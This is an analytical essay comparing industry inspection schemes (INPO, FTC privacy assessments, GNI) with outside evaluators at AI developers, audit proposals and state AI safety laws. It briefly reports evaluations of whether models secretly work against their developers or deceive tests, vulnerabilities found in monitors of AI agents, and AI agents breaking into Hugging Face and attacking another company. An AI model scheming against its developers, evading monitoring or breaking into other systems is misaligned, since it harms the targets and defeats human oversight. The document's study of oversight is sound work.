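If a utility ignores INPO's findings, INPO can take the matter to the utility's chief executive and then to its board of directors, and can finally suspend its membership. Suspension would put the utility's insurance at risk, so it is a much more serious threat than expulsion from Responsible Care was for a chemical company.

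INPO's authority grew after a long dispute over the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. In December 1984 its inspectors began reporting widespread safety problems there, including workers asleep on the job. INPO sent letters and arranged more inspections and meetings, but the owner's response did not satisfy it. The NRC eventually ordered the plant to shut down. INPO then convened a panel that condemned the owner's plan for restarting the plant, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

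At Peach Bottom, more than three years passed between the first reports and the dismissals, and the plant stopped only after a public regulator ordered it to. Private criticism from other utilities seems to have become much more effective once the owner needed the NRC's permission to restart. The oil-spill commission nevertheless treats the case as proof of INPO's power.

INPO still relies on the NRC in this way. If it learns that a plant has broken federal rules, it tells the utility to report the breach, and if the utility doesn't, INPO makes sure that the NRC finds out. NRC staff can also observe some INPO inspections if the utility agrees. These arrangements make it less likely that utilities will use confidentiality to protect each other.

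The largest American investment banks were also few and rich, but their voluntary scheme had weaker public oversight. The failure of one bank could hurt the others, yet this shared danger was evidently not enough to make them careful. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission let these banks assess their own risks. Four years later, after banks had badly underestimated the danger of a fall in house prices, the commission's chairman ended the programme and called it "fundamentally flawed".

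### Whether INPO made reactors safer

Claims Journal reported that American reactors ran about 60% of the time in the year after Three Mile Island and more than 90% by 2010. Utility officials often credit INPO for the increase. But time in operation measures productivity better than safety, since a plant could improve its figure by postponing a repair.

Unplanned shutdowns are a better measure. Most begin with a scram, a sudden emergency shutdown that puts great stress on equipment and can turn one fault into several. David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell (1996), in *Learning by Accident?*, studied 47 plants that were all operating before 1976. The rates below are unplanned shutdowns per year of reactor operation, calculated from their published totals.

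| Period | All unplanned shutdowns | Caused by equipment failure | Caused by operator error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976–1979 | 10.2 | 8.3 | 1.4 |
| 1980–1985 | 7.5 | 5.7 | 0.8 |
| 1986–1991 | 4.2 | 3.2 | 0.3 |

Shutdowns from operator error fell by about three-quarters, which fits the industry's investment in training. The number of training staff rose eightfold between 1979 and 1989, and the number of full-scale control-room simulators rose from 12 to 71 by 1988.

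David and colleagues also adjusted for how the risk of a shutdown changes with the time since a plant last refuelled and the length of its previous stoppage. After this adjustment, most of the decline came after 1985 and was concentrated in the plants that had been worst before the accident. Most of the others showed no significant improvement. This is consistent with inspectors putting the most pressure on the weakest plants, though some plants would have improved anyway after an unusually bad few years.

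The study cannot show how much of the improvement was due to INPO. After the accident, the NRC redesigned its rules and increased its own inspections, and in the late 1980s it kept several plants shut for years. David and colleagues describe the safety effort as led by the NRC. Every utility with a nuclear plant had joined INPO by the end of 1980, so, unlike with Responsible Care, there are no non-members to compare with its members. Owners also had a commercial reason to prevent shutdowns, because plants lose money whenever they stop.

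People in the industry also divide the credit. NEI, the industry's trade association, credits the utilities' own safety culture, the NRC, INPO and a change in the style of regulation in *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020). In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), INPO's Jeff Place says the utilities' teams deserve most of the credit.

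Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), gives the classic explanation of why utilities accepted such intrusive inspections. Before Three Mile Island, each utility had kept largely to itself. The accident showed that one badly run plant could threaten all the others, so each utility had a stake in how the others ran their plants. The utilities developed shared ideas about how a responsible operator behaves, and executives who fell short had to answer to people whose respect they wanted. Rees calls this communitarian regulation.

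His explanation fits the effort that chief executives put into INPO, but utilities may also have policed each other to avoid tighter government regulation. The National Academies noted that in the early 1980s, while the industry was building up INPO, the NRC considered regulating more tightly how utilities organised and managed themselves.

The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, has faulted both INPO and the NRC for inspecting some plants too gently, and has questioned whether INPO can be impartial when the industry funds it. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that corrosion had eaten deep into the lid of the reactor vessel. Neither INPO nor the NRC had prevented it. The next year INPO began special visits to look for this kind of corrosion.

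Nuclear plants still perform well by historical standards, but progress has slowed. At the end of 2024 the typical plant was available to produce over 93% of its potential output. Emergency shutdowns rose in late 2023 and early 2024 after two years of record lows, and INPO acknowledges that its members are struggling to halve the number of consequential events from the 2021 level.

### The Google and Facebook orders

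Internet companies have faced inspections under Federal Trade Commission (FTC) orders against deception. Campaigners' complaints preceded the FTC's orders against both Google and Facebook.

In February 2010 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group, complained about Google Buzz, a social network that Google had added to its email service in a way that could reveal whom a user emailed most. In 2011 the FTC and Google agreed an order that required a privacy programme and an outside assessment every two years for 20 years. In 2012 Google paid a $22.5 million penalty for breaking the order, after it told users of Apple's Safari browser that it would not track them with advertising cookies and then tracked them.

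EPIC and other groups had complained about Facebook in December 2009. The FTC's order became final in August 2012. It barred Facebook from misleading people about which outsiders could obtain their information or how Facebook checked that those outsiders protected it. According to EPIC (2018), the order also required an outside assessment every two years.

Facebook chose the accounting firm PwC for this work, subject to the FTC's approval. The first assessment, PwC's *Report of Independent Accountants* (2013), examined management's statement that Facebook had a comprehensive privacy programme, using criteria specific to the company. This is a limited kind of inspection. If the nut-free restaurant chain wrote its own checklist and hired someone to confirm that its cooks followed it, the chain could pass while a supplier delivered almond flour, as long as the checklist didn't cover suppliers.

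Between 2014 and 2016, the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained the data of up to 87 million Facebook users. Most had never dealt with the consultancy, which got their data through an app their friends had used. PwC's 2017 report on Facebook covered much of this period. After the scandal broke, The Star's *PwC had cleared Facebook's privacy practices in leak period* (2018) reported that PwC had concluded Facebook's privacy controls were "operating with sufficient effectiveness".

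PwC may have tested Facebook's controls competently and still missed the danger of letting apps collect information about their users' friends. Facebook had long allowed this, so an assessor who checked whether the company followed its own procedures could have found little wrong. The public couldn't judge whether that had happened. EPIC had to use freedom-of-information law to obtain the 54-page report, and the Daily Herald noted that the redactions hid even what PwC had studied.

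PwC later reached a very different conclusion. During the FTC's investigation of the scandal, PwC told Facebook that it could not complete its next assessment, but that it would have found the controls insufficiently effective (The Hill's *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy* describes the document). Either the controls had worsened or PwC had become stricter under public scrutiny.

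The FTC had also missed opportunities to act. EPIC's *Facebook’s 2011 FTC Consent Order* points out that the FTC did not charge Facebook with any violation between 2012 and 2018, despite numerous complaints. EPIC believes that enforcing the order could have prevented the Cambridge Analytica breach. This is plausible, since the order dealt directly with outsiders' access to data, but nobody can test it. EPIC sued in 2012 to make the FTC enforce the Google order, but a federal court held that the court had no power to review the agency's decision.

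In July 2019 the FTC (2019) announced a $5 billion penalty against Facebook. The agency alleged that the company had repeatedly used deceptive disclosures and settings, and had done too little about apps it knew were breaking its rules. The table compares the two penalties with each company's revenue in the previous year.

| Penalty | Amount | Previous year's revenue | Share of revenue | Equivalent time |
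|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2012 | $22.5 million | $37.9 billion | 0.06% | about 5 hours |
| Facebook, 2019 | $5 billion | $55.8 billion | 9% | about 33 days |

Google's penalty was too small to matter to its finances, and Facebook's, though large enough, came almost seven years after the order became final. Delay weakens a penalty's deterrent effect. If a company discounts future costs by 10% a year, a $5 billion penalty five years away is equivalent to about $3.1 billion today. Critics quoted in EPIC's *Challenge to FTC/Facebook 2019 Settlement* compared Facebook's penalty to a parking ticket and objected that the settlement protected the company and its officers from claims over a wide range of earlier conduct.

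The groups' 2009 complaint nevertheless had a lasting effect. The FTC could fine Facebook in 2019 only because the company was already under the order that followed the complaint. The new settlement also strengthened the assessments. The assessor already needed the FTC's approval, but the FTC could now also remove it, and the assessor had to gather evidence independently instead of relying mainly on management's statements.

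### The Global Network Initiative

The Global Network Initiative (GNI) assesses what internet companies do when governments ask them to censor material or hand over users' data. Yahoo, Google and Microsoft founded it in 2008 with human-rights groups, investors and academics, after Yahoo had given the Chinese authorities information about the journalist Shi Tao, who then went to prison. Members join voluntarily and promise to protect free expression and privacy.

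A company hires and pays its own assessor, chosen from a list that the Global Network Initiative (GNI) has approved. The assessor reads the company's policies, interviews staff and studies selected cases in which governments made demands. The company can withhold trade secrets, legally privileged documents and anything that the law forbids it to reveal. The assessor's report goes to the GNI's board, which includes company representatives. The board decides whether the company is making a good-faith effort to keep its promises. The public sees a summary and the board's verdict, but not the full report.

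In June 2013 newspapers began to publish leaked documents about surveillance by the US National Security Agency. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that had belonged to the GNI from the start, resigned that October. EFF (2013) wrote in its resignation letter that it no longer felt able to put its name to joint statements about the security of member companies' products, because the companies could not tell the GNI's other members about secret government orders.

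Besides criticizing the choice of assessor, EFF did not believe that any audit, however independent, would uncover weaknesses that a government had secretly imposed. Higher pay or a stricter selection process would not have helped an assessor find them, because the company might have broken the law by answering her questions. Access would have required a change in secrecy law or an inspector with official clearance, who might still have been unable to publish anything useful.

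EFF left the GNI on good terms. It wrote that internet companies had become more aware of the risks of censorship and surveillance, and that many now published reports on government demands, thanks in great part to initiatives like the GNI. This credit is valuable evidence because it came from a critic that was leaving, though bad publicity about Yahoo and Google in China may also have contributed to these changes.

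Three months later the GNI's board announced that Google, Microsoft and Yahoo had all complied with its principles. New York University's Center for Business and Human Rights resigned from the GNI in 2016. In *NYU Center for Business and Human Rights resigns its membership*, Labowitz and Posner (2016) complained that the GNI lacked staff, money and a shared purpose, and called for a credible and transparent system for evaluating companies. Unlike EFF's objection, theirs concerned problems that the GNI itself could have fixed.

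### Why the three schemes had different results

| | INPO | FTC orders before 2019 | GNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector | INPO staff and employees of other utilities | An audit firm chosen by the company and approved by the FTC | An assessor chosen by the company from an approved list |
| Access | Two weeks on site, simulator exercises and regular operating data | The company's privacy controls, tested against management's own statement | Policies, interviews and selected cases, but no secret orders |
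| Publication | Industry trends, but no plant's grade | Heavily redacted reports | A summary and the board's verdict |
| Sanction | Pressure from other chief executives, higher premiums, suspension, and action by the NRC | Financial penalties sought by the FTC | Possible loss of membership and reputation |

INPO has the strongest claim to success, although nobody has separated its effect from the NRC's. The Facebook assessments gave no warning when one was badly needed. The GNI's results are harder to judge because outsiders can't see how often its members resisted government demands. Three cases are too few to show which feature matters most, but some explanations fit them better than others.

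INPO publishes less about individual firms than the GNI does, so publication does not explain its apparent advantage. Its findings do reach people who can hurt a careless utility: other chief executives, the insurer and sometimes the NRC. The FTC also received Facebook's assessments and had the power to act, but the assessments gave it no reason to. A private report can work if a powerful reader takes an interest in it, but the public cannot tell whether one does.

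Independence from the industry doesn't explain the difference either, because INPO's board consists largely of the people whose plants it inspects. But no single utility can replace INPO with a more lenient inspector, and a utility's dues depend on how many sites and reactors it has. With 22 members, the average member contributes at most about $5 million, or 4.5% of the budget, so INPO could survive losing a member it had offended. Facebook chose its own auditor, much as polluting plants in Gujarat did before the experiment there, although the FTC had to approve Facebook's choice.

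Access and expertise probably mattered a great deal. INPO matches the industry's salaries and borrows its engineers, so its teams know how a plant should run, and they also watch people at work. PwC had skilled auditors, but the order let them start from management's description of the programme, which could omit problems that management had overlooked or preferred not to mention.

Nuclear plants are also easier to compare than internet companies. When the oil-spill commission wrote its report, 26 utilities ran 104 American reactors at 66 sites. The plants have similar equipment and frequent minor faults to count, so an inspector can spot a poorly run plant long before it has a serious accident. Facebook has no close equivalent to compare it with, and a privacy failure there may stay hidden until a journalist or former employee reveals it.

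The size of the possible sanction explains less of the difference between the two industries. Facebook's $5 billion penalty was about 45 times INPO's annual budget, but it could not deter a breach the company expected nobody to find. INPO's grades cost a utility far less, but INPO issues them about every two years whether or not anything has gone wrong.

Finally, the two industries differ in how one company's failure affects its competitors. A meltdown in one state could close reactors in another, while people who leave Facebook over a privacy scandal may spend more time on Google's YouTube. Google therefore has little reason to send its engineers to improve Facebook's controls, and Facebook has a good reason to keep them out. The oil-spill commission saw a similar obstacle to copying INPO in offshore drilling, where companies use different technologies and guard them from each other.

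An inspection body for such companies could still charge compulsory dues, match the industry's salaries and choose its own inspectors. It would have to hire them permanently instead of borrowing them from competitors, and their knowledge would go out of date unless they spent a lot of time inside the companies. The same concern applies to outside evaluators stationed at AI developers. Companies that do not fear one another's accidents would also be less likely to press each other to act on the findings, so the body would need a regulator, insurer or large customer to apply that pressure.

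## Outside evaluators inside AI companies

Leading AI developers have made three rounds of voluntary safety commitments since 2023, but only the latest calls for an outsider to check whether their safety controls work. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let evaluators do this inside their offices. These evaluators can see much that the public can't, but the company chooses them and limits what they may see and publish.

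### Promises from 2023 to 2026

By July 2024, nine companies had joined the seven original signatories of the 2023 White House commitments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists eight promises. The companies agreed to test their models, report what the models could and couldn't do, share information about risks, and protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. They also agreed to reward outsiders who reported faults, label AI-generated content, study AI's risks to society, and support the use of AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

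At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI developers promised to publish frameworks explaining what level of risk they would consider intolerable and how they would stay below it. In February 2025, the *Updates* page of METR, a non-profit evaluator, listed eight developers that had published a safety policy.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. The first is a set of technical controls, with which a company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use, and makes sure that they don't hack into other systems. In the second, an internal team checks that these controls work and that the company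 fixes any problems. In the third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work. In the fourth, an independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the other layers and has to ensure that the company acts on them.

Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that the accord sets up no common auditor and prescribes no single testing method. The outside auditor reports to the company's own board, and the four layers do not require anyone to publish the report. They also carry no penalty for a company that ignores them and give staff and users no way to complain.

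Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no new legal requirements. The Federal Trade Commission might treat a broken promise to hire an auditor as deceptive, as it could a breach of the 2023 pledges. But a company that hired a lenient auditor would arguably have kept its word. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which might make this loophole harder to use.

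### Scoring the 2023 promises

Wang and colleagues tested how well 16 companies had kept the 2023 promises. They divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company tests its models with outside help, and searched the companies' own public documents up to the end of 2024. A company scored 1 on an indicator if the documents showed it had done what it promised, and 0 otherwise. The last column of the table converts the percentages into points.

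| Measure | Score | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Highest company (OpenAI) | 83% | 25 of 30 |
| Average of all 16 companies | 53% | about 254 of 480 |
| Lowest company (Apple) | 13% | 4 of 30 |
| Average for public reporting | 64% | 72 of 112 |
| Average for third-party reporting | 34% | 11 of 32 |
| Average for protecting model weights | 17% | 8 of 48 |

"Third-party reporting" sounds like reports by outside evaluators, but its two indicators concern only rewards for people who find faults, often called bug bounties.

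The scores measure public evidence that companies kept their promises, not whether they kept them. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, but a careful company has good reason not to publish details of its defences that could help thieves. The scores can also be too high. Because Wang and colleagues left out press reports and leaks, a company could earn a point by describing a security programme that no outsider had seen.

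The six highest scores went to the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers. They may have kept their promises better than the rest, or just published more. Some of the promises were also more relevant to them, since several other signatories mostly don't build models. The study didn't compare signatories with companies that had made no promises, so it can't show what the promises changed.

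Wang and colleagues recommend more precise promises, followed six months later by a public report on how each company has met them. They also want outsiders to be able to verify these reports. Where publishing the details would be dangerous, as with security, verification would probably require an evaluator with access to the company.

### METR's team at Anthropic

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that six employees of METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) had company laptops, office space and access to internal systems. Their access was roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, Anthropic also encouraged its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with colleagues.

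Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions in a few narrow categories. METR may publicly object to a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

The exclusions cover customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture (the design of the models). Reuters describes this information as off limits to METR, while CNA says Anthropic can redact it from METR's reports. Redaction would be much less restrictive, because an evaluator who has seen a model's design can take it into account even if Anthropic redacts it from her report.

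Evaluators in the lowest of three tiers carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can publicly challenge. METR, the only evaluator in the highest tier, has similar publication rights but much greater access.

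These terms followed a dispute over who would control the reports. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for evaluators to publish their main findings without editorial control, and OpenAI had promised them editorial independence. But on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication, according to two people familiar with the talks cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. By 8 October, one person said, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed.

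Both companies disputed this account. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions, and that it reserved approval for new ones. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. The claims about the talks come from unnamed sources, but Reuters also saw a contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Anthropic did keep a right of approval in its lowest tier.

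### How METR's terms have varied

METR's terms for working with AI developers have varied widely. It ran its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that METR had no right to disclose its findings outside the companies, and that nobody formally expected the findings to affect decisions about model releases.

| Work | Access | Control over publication |
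|---|---|---|
| Early tests of GPT-4 and Claude | Informal pilots | METR had no right to disclose findings |
| Pilot with four developers, February–March 2026 | Best internal models and non-public information | Companies could redact their own information or withdraw, but not block the public report |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | Remote access to the model over ten business days | Anthropic could review and edit the text, and METR signed off the final version |
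| Pace of AI research at Anthropic, August–October 2026 | Internal data and staff interviews | Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had |
| Resident team at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk staff | No veto, and narrow redactions that METR can contest |

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) explains that any company could leave without explanation until it approved the use of its non-public information. This may have persuaded nervous companies to join, but it also let a company with bad results withdraw. Readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and then left.

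METR sent the four companies a draft a week before publication for their information, not their approval. It made minor corrections and added some information in response to their comments. This gave the companies a chance to correct mistakes without letting them delay the report.

The terms for outside evaluators haven't improved steadily. In September, METR (2026) accepted more company control over its text evaluating Claude Opus 5.5 than it had accepted in the spring. The text was a summary for Anthropic's own document about the model, which may explain why Anthropic could edit it.

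METR's later study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR published its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know that much of the evidence is missing, but they can't check METR's reasoning.

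Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said this study was separate from the new programme of resident evaluators (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). The study therefore can't show how the narrower redaction rules for the resident team will work.

### OpenAI's four evaluators

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees have. On 16 November, the company announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had made agreements with four organisations. The table draws on the evaluators' descriptions and on ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

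| Evaluator | What it will examine | Reported terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, or training by reward | Narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception | Six weeks on site |
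| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

Goodfire's work sounds more like technical help than inspection, since it includes debugging and is mainly for OpenAI's researchers. The other three have clearer questions to answer about whether OpenAI's safety measures work.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can in many cases approve individual members of the evaluators' teams and choose which of its staff they speak to. In Apollo's case, the company can also withhold information for security reasons, to protect intellectual property or because sharing it isn't technically feasible.

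If an OpenAI employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that no evaluator could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages either (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time.

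Apollo described its publication terms in an announcement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for a redaction solely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

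The rule on confirming information could prevent Apollo from publishing office gossip as fact. But it also makes staff less useful as sources about a broken promise, because they often know things that nobody has written down. An employee who spoke to Apollo would have to trust that OpenAI would not identify them from the request for confirmation. The rule on approved staff creates a similar risk.

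Altman's promise therefore remains largely unfulfilled, although OpenAI has agreed to more than any law required. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published on 13 November, describes a six-week project, so substantial findings were unlikely before the end of 2026.

In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another non-profit, had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for detecting misbehaviour by its own AI agents. They found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee had spent three weeks on similar tests at Anthropic earlier in the year and also found several.

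### A proposal for full audits

Anthropic and OpenAI negotiated terms with their evaluators separately, so one evaluator's favourable report may mean much less than another's. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common system of audits, in which independent experts use confidential information to verify a developer's safety and security claims and judge its practices against relevant standards.

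One proposal would have auditors examine the whole AI company, including models that it uses only internally, because a model can cause harm before its release. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and wider social harms such as addiction to AI.

Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance and recommend the first as a minimum for developers near the frontier. At that level, which matched best practice when they wrote in January 2026, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. The researchers want the most advanced developers to reach the second level soon, where auditors see more confidential information and take less on trust. At the fourth level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Nobody yet knows how to carry out audits at the third and fourth levels.

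An auditor's conclusion can become outdated within days if the company changes a model. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state the assumptions behind each conclusion, which would expire when those assumptions no longer hold. Auditors would combine occasional deep reviews with automatic monitoring and extra checks after a major release or incident.

Proposals to protect auditors' independence include standard contract terms, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. Another proposal is to explore ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. A proposed non-profit "auditor of auditors", whose standards the government would approve, could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It would resemble the body that oversees the accountants of American listed companies.

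The proposal addresses several of the problems that weakened inspections in Gujarat and at Facebook, but it doesn't force any company to accept an audit. Brundage and colleagues suggest that insurers and government buyers could put some pressure on companies to accept one, for example by requiring audits before a public agency buys an AI system. Some co-authors work for METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would have a larger role if the proposal succeeded.

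### Laws on audits and evaluators

Illinois has gone furthest in requiring audits by law. METR compares Illinois's rules with those of California, New York and the European Union in a summary updated in July 2026.

| Law | Outside check | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | No compulsory audit, but developers must publish how they work with outsiders and how far evaluators took part in assessing a new model | In force since 1 January 2026 |
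| New York, RAISE Act | Similar to California | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Yearly independent audit | Takes effect 1 January 2027, with audits from 1 January 2028 |
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | The code calls for independent evaluators for new frontier models, and at least every six months for the most capable | Duties since 2 August 2025, enforcement since 2 August 2026 |

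The Illinois audit requirement applies to developers that train very large models and earn more than $500 million a year. The auditor must understand AI safety and have no financial interest in the developer, and her pay can't depend on what she finds. The developer must give her all the materials she reasonably needs, but can require her to read them on site. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of her report within 30 days of receiving it.

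The developer chooses and pays the auditor, who checks whether the developer has followed its own safety framework and published the required reports. The auditor doesn't have to decide whether the models are safe. This arrangement resembles Responsible Care's certification, which had no measurable effect on emissions or accidents. But an auditor could catch a developer that didn't run the tests it promised, if the framework is precise enough.

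In all three states a developer must follow the framework it publishes. California can fine it up to $1 million per violation, and the other two states have similar penalties. For a company that earns $500 million a year, $1 million is about 18 hours of revenue. Skipping a test could easily be worth more than that to the company.

The EU code is voluntary, but developers that don't sign it have to show in another way that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed, and Meta has not. Developers can skip outside evaluation if a new model counts as similarly safe to an earlier one, or safer. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) criticise the code for requiring "appropriate" access without specifying what this means in practice. The code does recommend at least 20 business days for testing a model before release, twice as long as METR had with Claude Opus 5.5.

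METR's summary lists no US federal law of this kind. The accord leaves open turning its measures into law later, but Trump has said that AI companies should police themselves.

### The companies choose the evaluators

METR seems less exposed to financial pressure than Gujarat's auditors were. According to its *Featured Research*, METR accepts no payment for risk assessments, although companies give it access to models and free use of them. Donations fund its work, and in August 2026 it reported about $71 million in new funding commitments over six months.

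METR still depends on companies for access, and it acknowledges that this affects what it writes. In the spring pilot, it objected only to redactions it considered particularly important. It also left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that were not especially relevant to its conclusions. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, METR and Redwood investigated. They said they had worried about discouraging developers from inviting evaluators after future incidents, and that this influenced how they drafted and redacted their report.

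Although METR depends on its host companies for access, it has repeatedly criticised them in public. In May METR (2026) found that part of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. In November METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models had been low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). A company could still choose a friendlier evaluator next time.

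More than 200 researchers have signed a public letter from evaluators that calls for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. Standard terms of this kind would stop a company from offering access only to whoever accepts the most restrictions, but the company could still choose the evaluator it expects to be most lenient. To prevent that, someone else would have to assign evaluators, as researchers did with auditors in Gujarat.

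### Too few evaluators

Assigning evaluators at random would be difficult because so few organisations can do the work. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people can't audit a leading AI developer. Anthropic had compared its arrangement to the way regulators station examiners in large banks. Krell replies that those banks get larger teams with rotating members, and that examiners have decades of experience to draw on.

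The three-week tests of monitoring systems show that even one or two people can find real faults, though they can't show that a company has no others. Suppose a developer has 20 projects that matter for safety, and a resident team can examine five closely in a year. If the team picks them at random, it has a one-in-four chance of examining the one project in which the company broke a promise. A tip from an employee could lead the team straight to that project, so restrictions on whom evaluators may meet especially hamper a small team.

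AI tools can help evaluators read more, but they also introduce mistakes. METR and Redwood had so much material to review after the Hugging Face incident that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. They acknowledged that these agents had much worse judgement than human researchers.

Attempts to protect secrets could make the shortage worse. One measure discussed in October would have stopped evaluators stationed at one developer from working at another at the same time. METR has since agreed to work at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so the companies evidently did not apply such a ban to whole organisations. If a ban applies to individuals, evaluation organisations will need more staff and will find it harder to compare companies.

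### Trade secrets and redactions

Developers have good reason to worry about leaks. An evaluator's employees could take valuable knowledge to a competitor, and hackers could target the evaluator's computers. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models, and later searched METR's public systems for weaknesses. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information.

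Companies can reduce this risk without censoring the reports, for example by keeping sensitive files on their own premises and computers. Evaluators can also agree to wait before taking a job with a competitor. Another idea from the October talks, having a company employee watch the evaluators work, would be much more harmful because staff might not speak freely in front of a colleague.

McCandlish defends Anthropic's heavy redactions partly on safety grounds. He argues that a detailed account of what was speeding up the company's research would help other developers go faster and so increase the danger METR was studying. He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. His argument is reasonable for technical methods, but a company could use it to justify removing almost any evidence of how powerful its systems are becoming.

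METR can publicly object to a redaction at Anthropic, but readers must then decide whom to believe without seeing the evidence. Brundage and colleagues suggest sending full reports to company boards and, in some cases, to regulators. Illinois will require developers to keep an unredacted copy of each audit report for as long as they offer the model and for five years afterwards. The state's attorney general and emergency-management agency will receive the redacted version and will be able to request access to the unredacted copy.

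## Complaints and lawsuits over AI companies' safety promises

Evaluators can check an AI company's safety promises only where the company gives them access. If they miss a breach, someone else has to report it. Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has required the largest developers to follow their own published safety plans. Within the year, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking that law, and three researchers said the company had fired them for being outspoken or for working with outsiders. The state then sued OpenAI after the company's AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human direction, attacked another company.

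### Who can complain about a disaster that hasn't happened

A promise to prevent AI disasters protects nearly everyone a little, whereas a restaurant's promise of a nut-free kitchen protects diners with allergies, who can complain if they react to a dessert. Suppose an AI company skips a promised test, and this raises the chance of a $10 billion disaster by one in a thousand. The expected loss is $10 million, or 25 cents for each of California's roughly 40 million residents. That is too little to sue over, and unless the disaster happens, nobody has a loss that a judge could compensate.

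California's standing rules also make it harder for private individuals to sue over an AI company's safety promises. The state's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, but a private individual can sue under it only if they lost money or property because of the practice. They can sue over a public nuisance, which is an interference with rights that a community shares, only if it harmed them in particular. The attorney general can bring either claim without meeting these requirements.

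Users can sue if a product injures them. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), for example, includes claims of defective design, failure to warn and "negligent undertaking". Under the American law of negligent undertaking, someone who takes on the task of protecting others and does it carelessly may be liable for the resulting harm. An injured user might therefore be able to hold a company to a safety measure it adopted voluntarily. But this helps only after an injury, and until then a user may even welcome a skipped test because it brought the new model out sooner.

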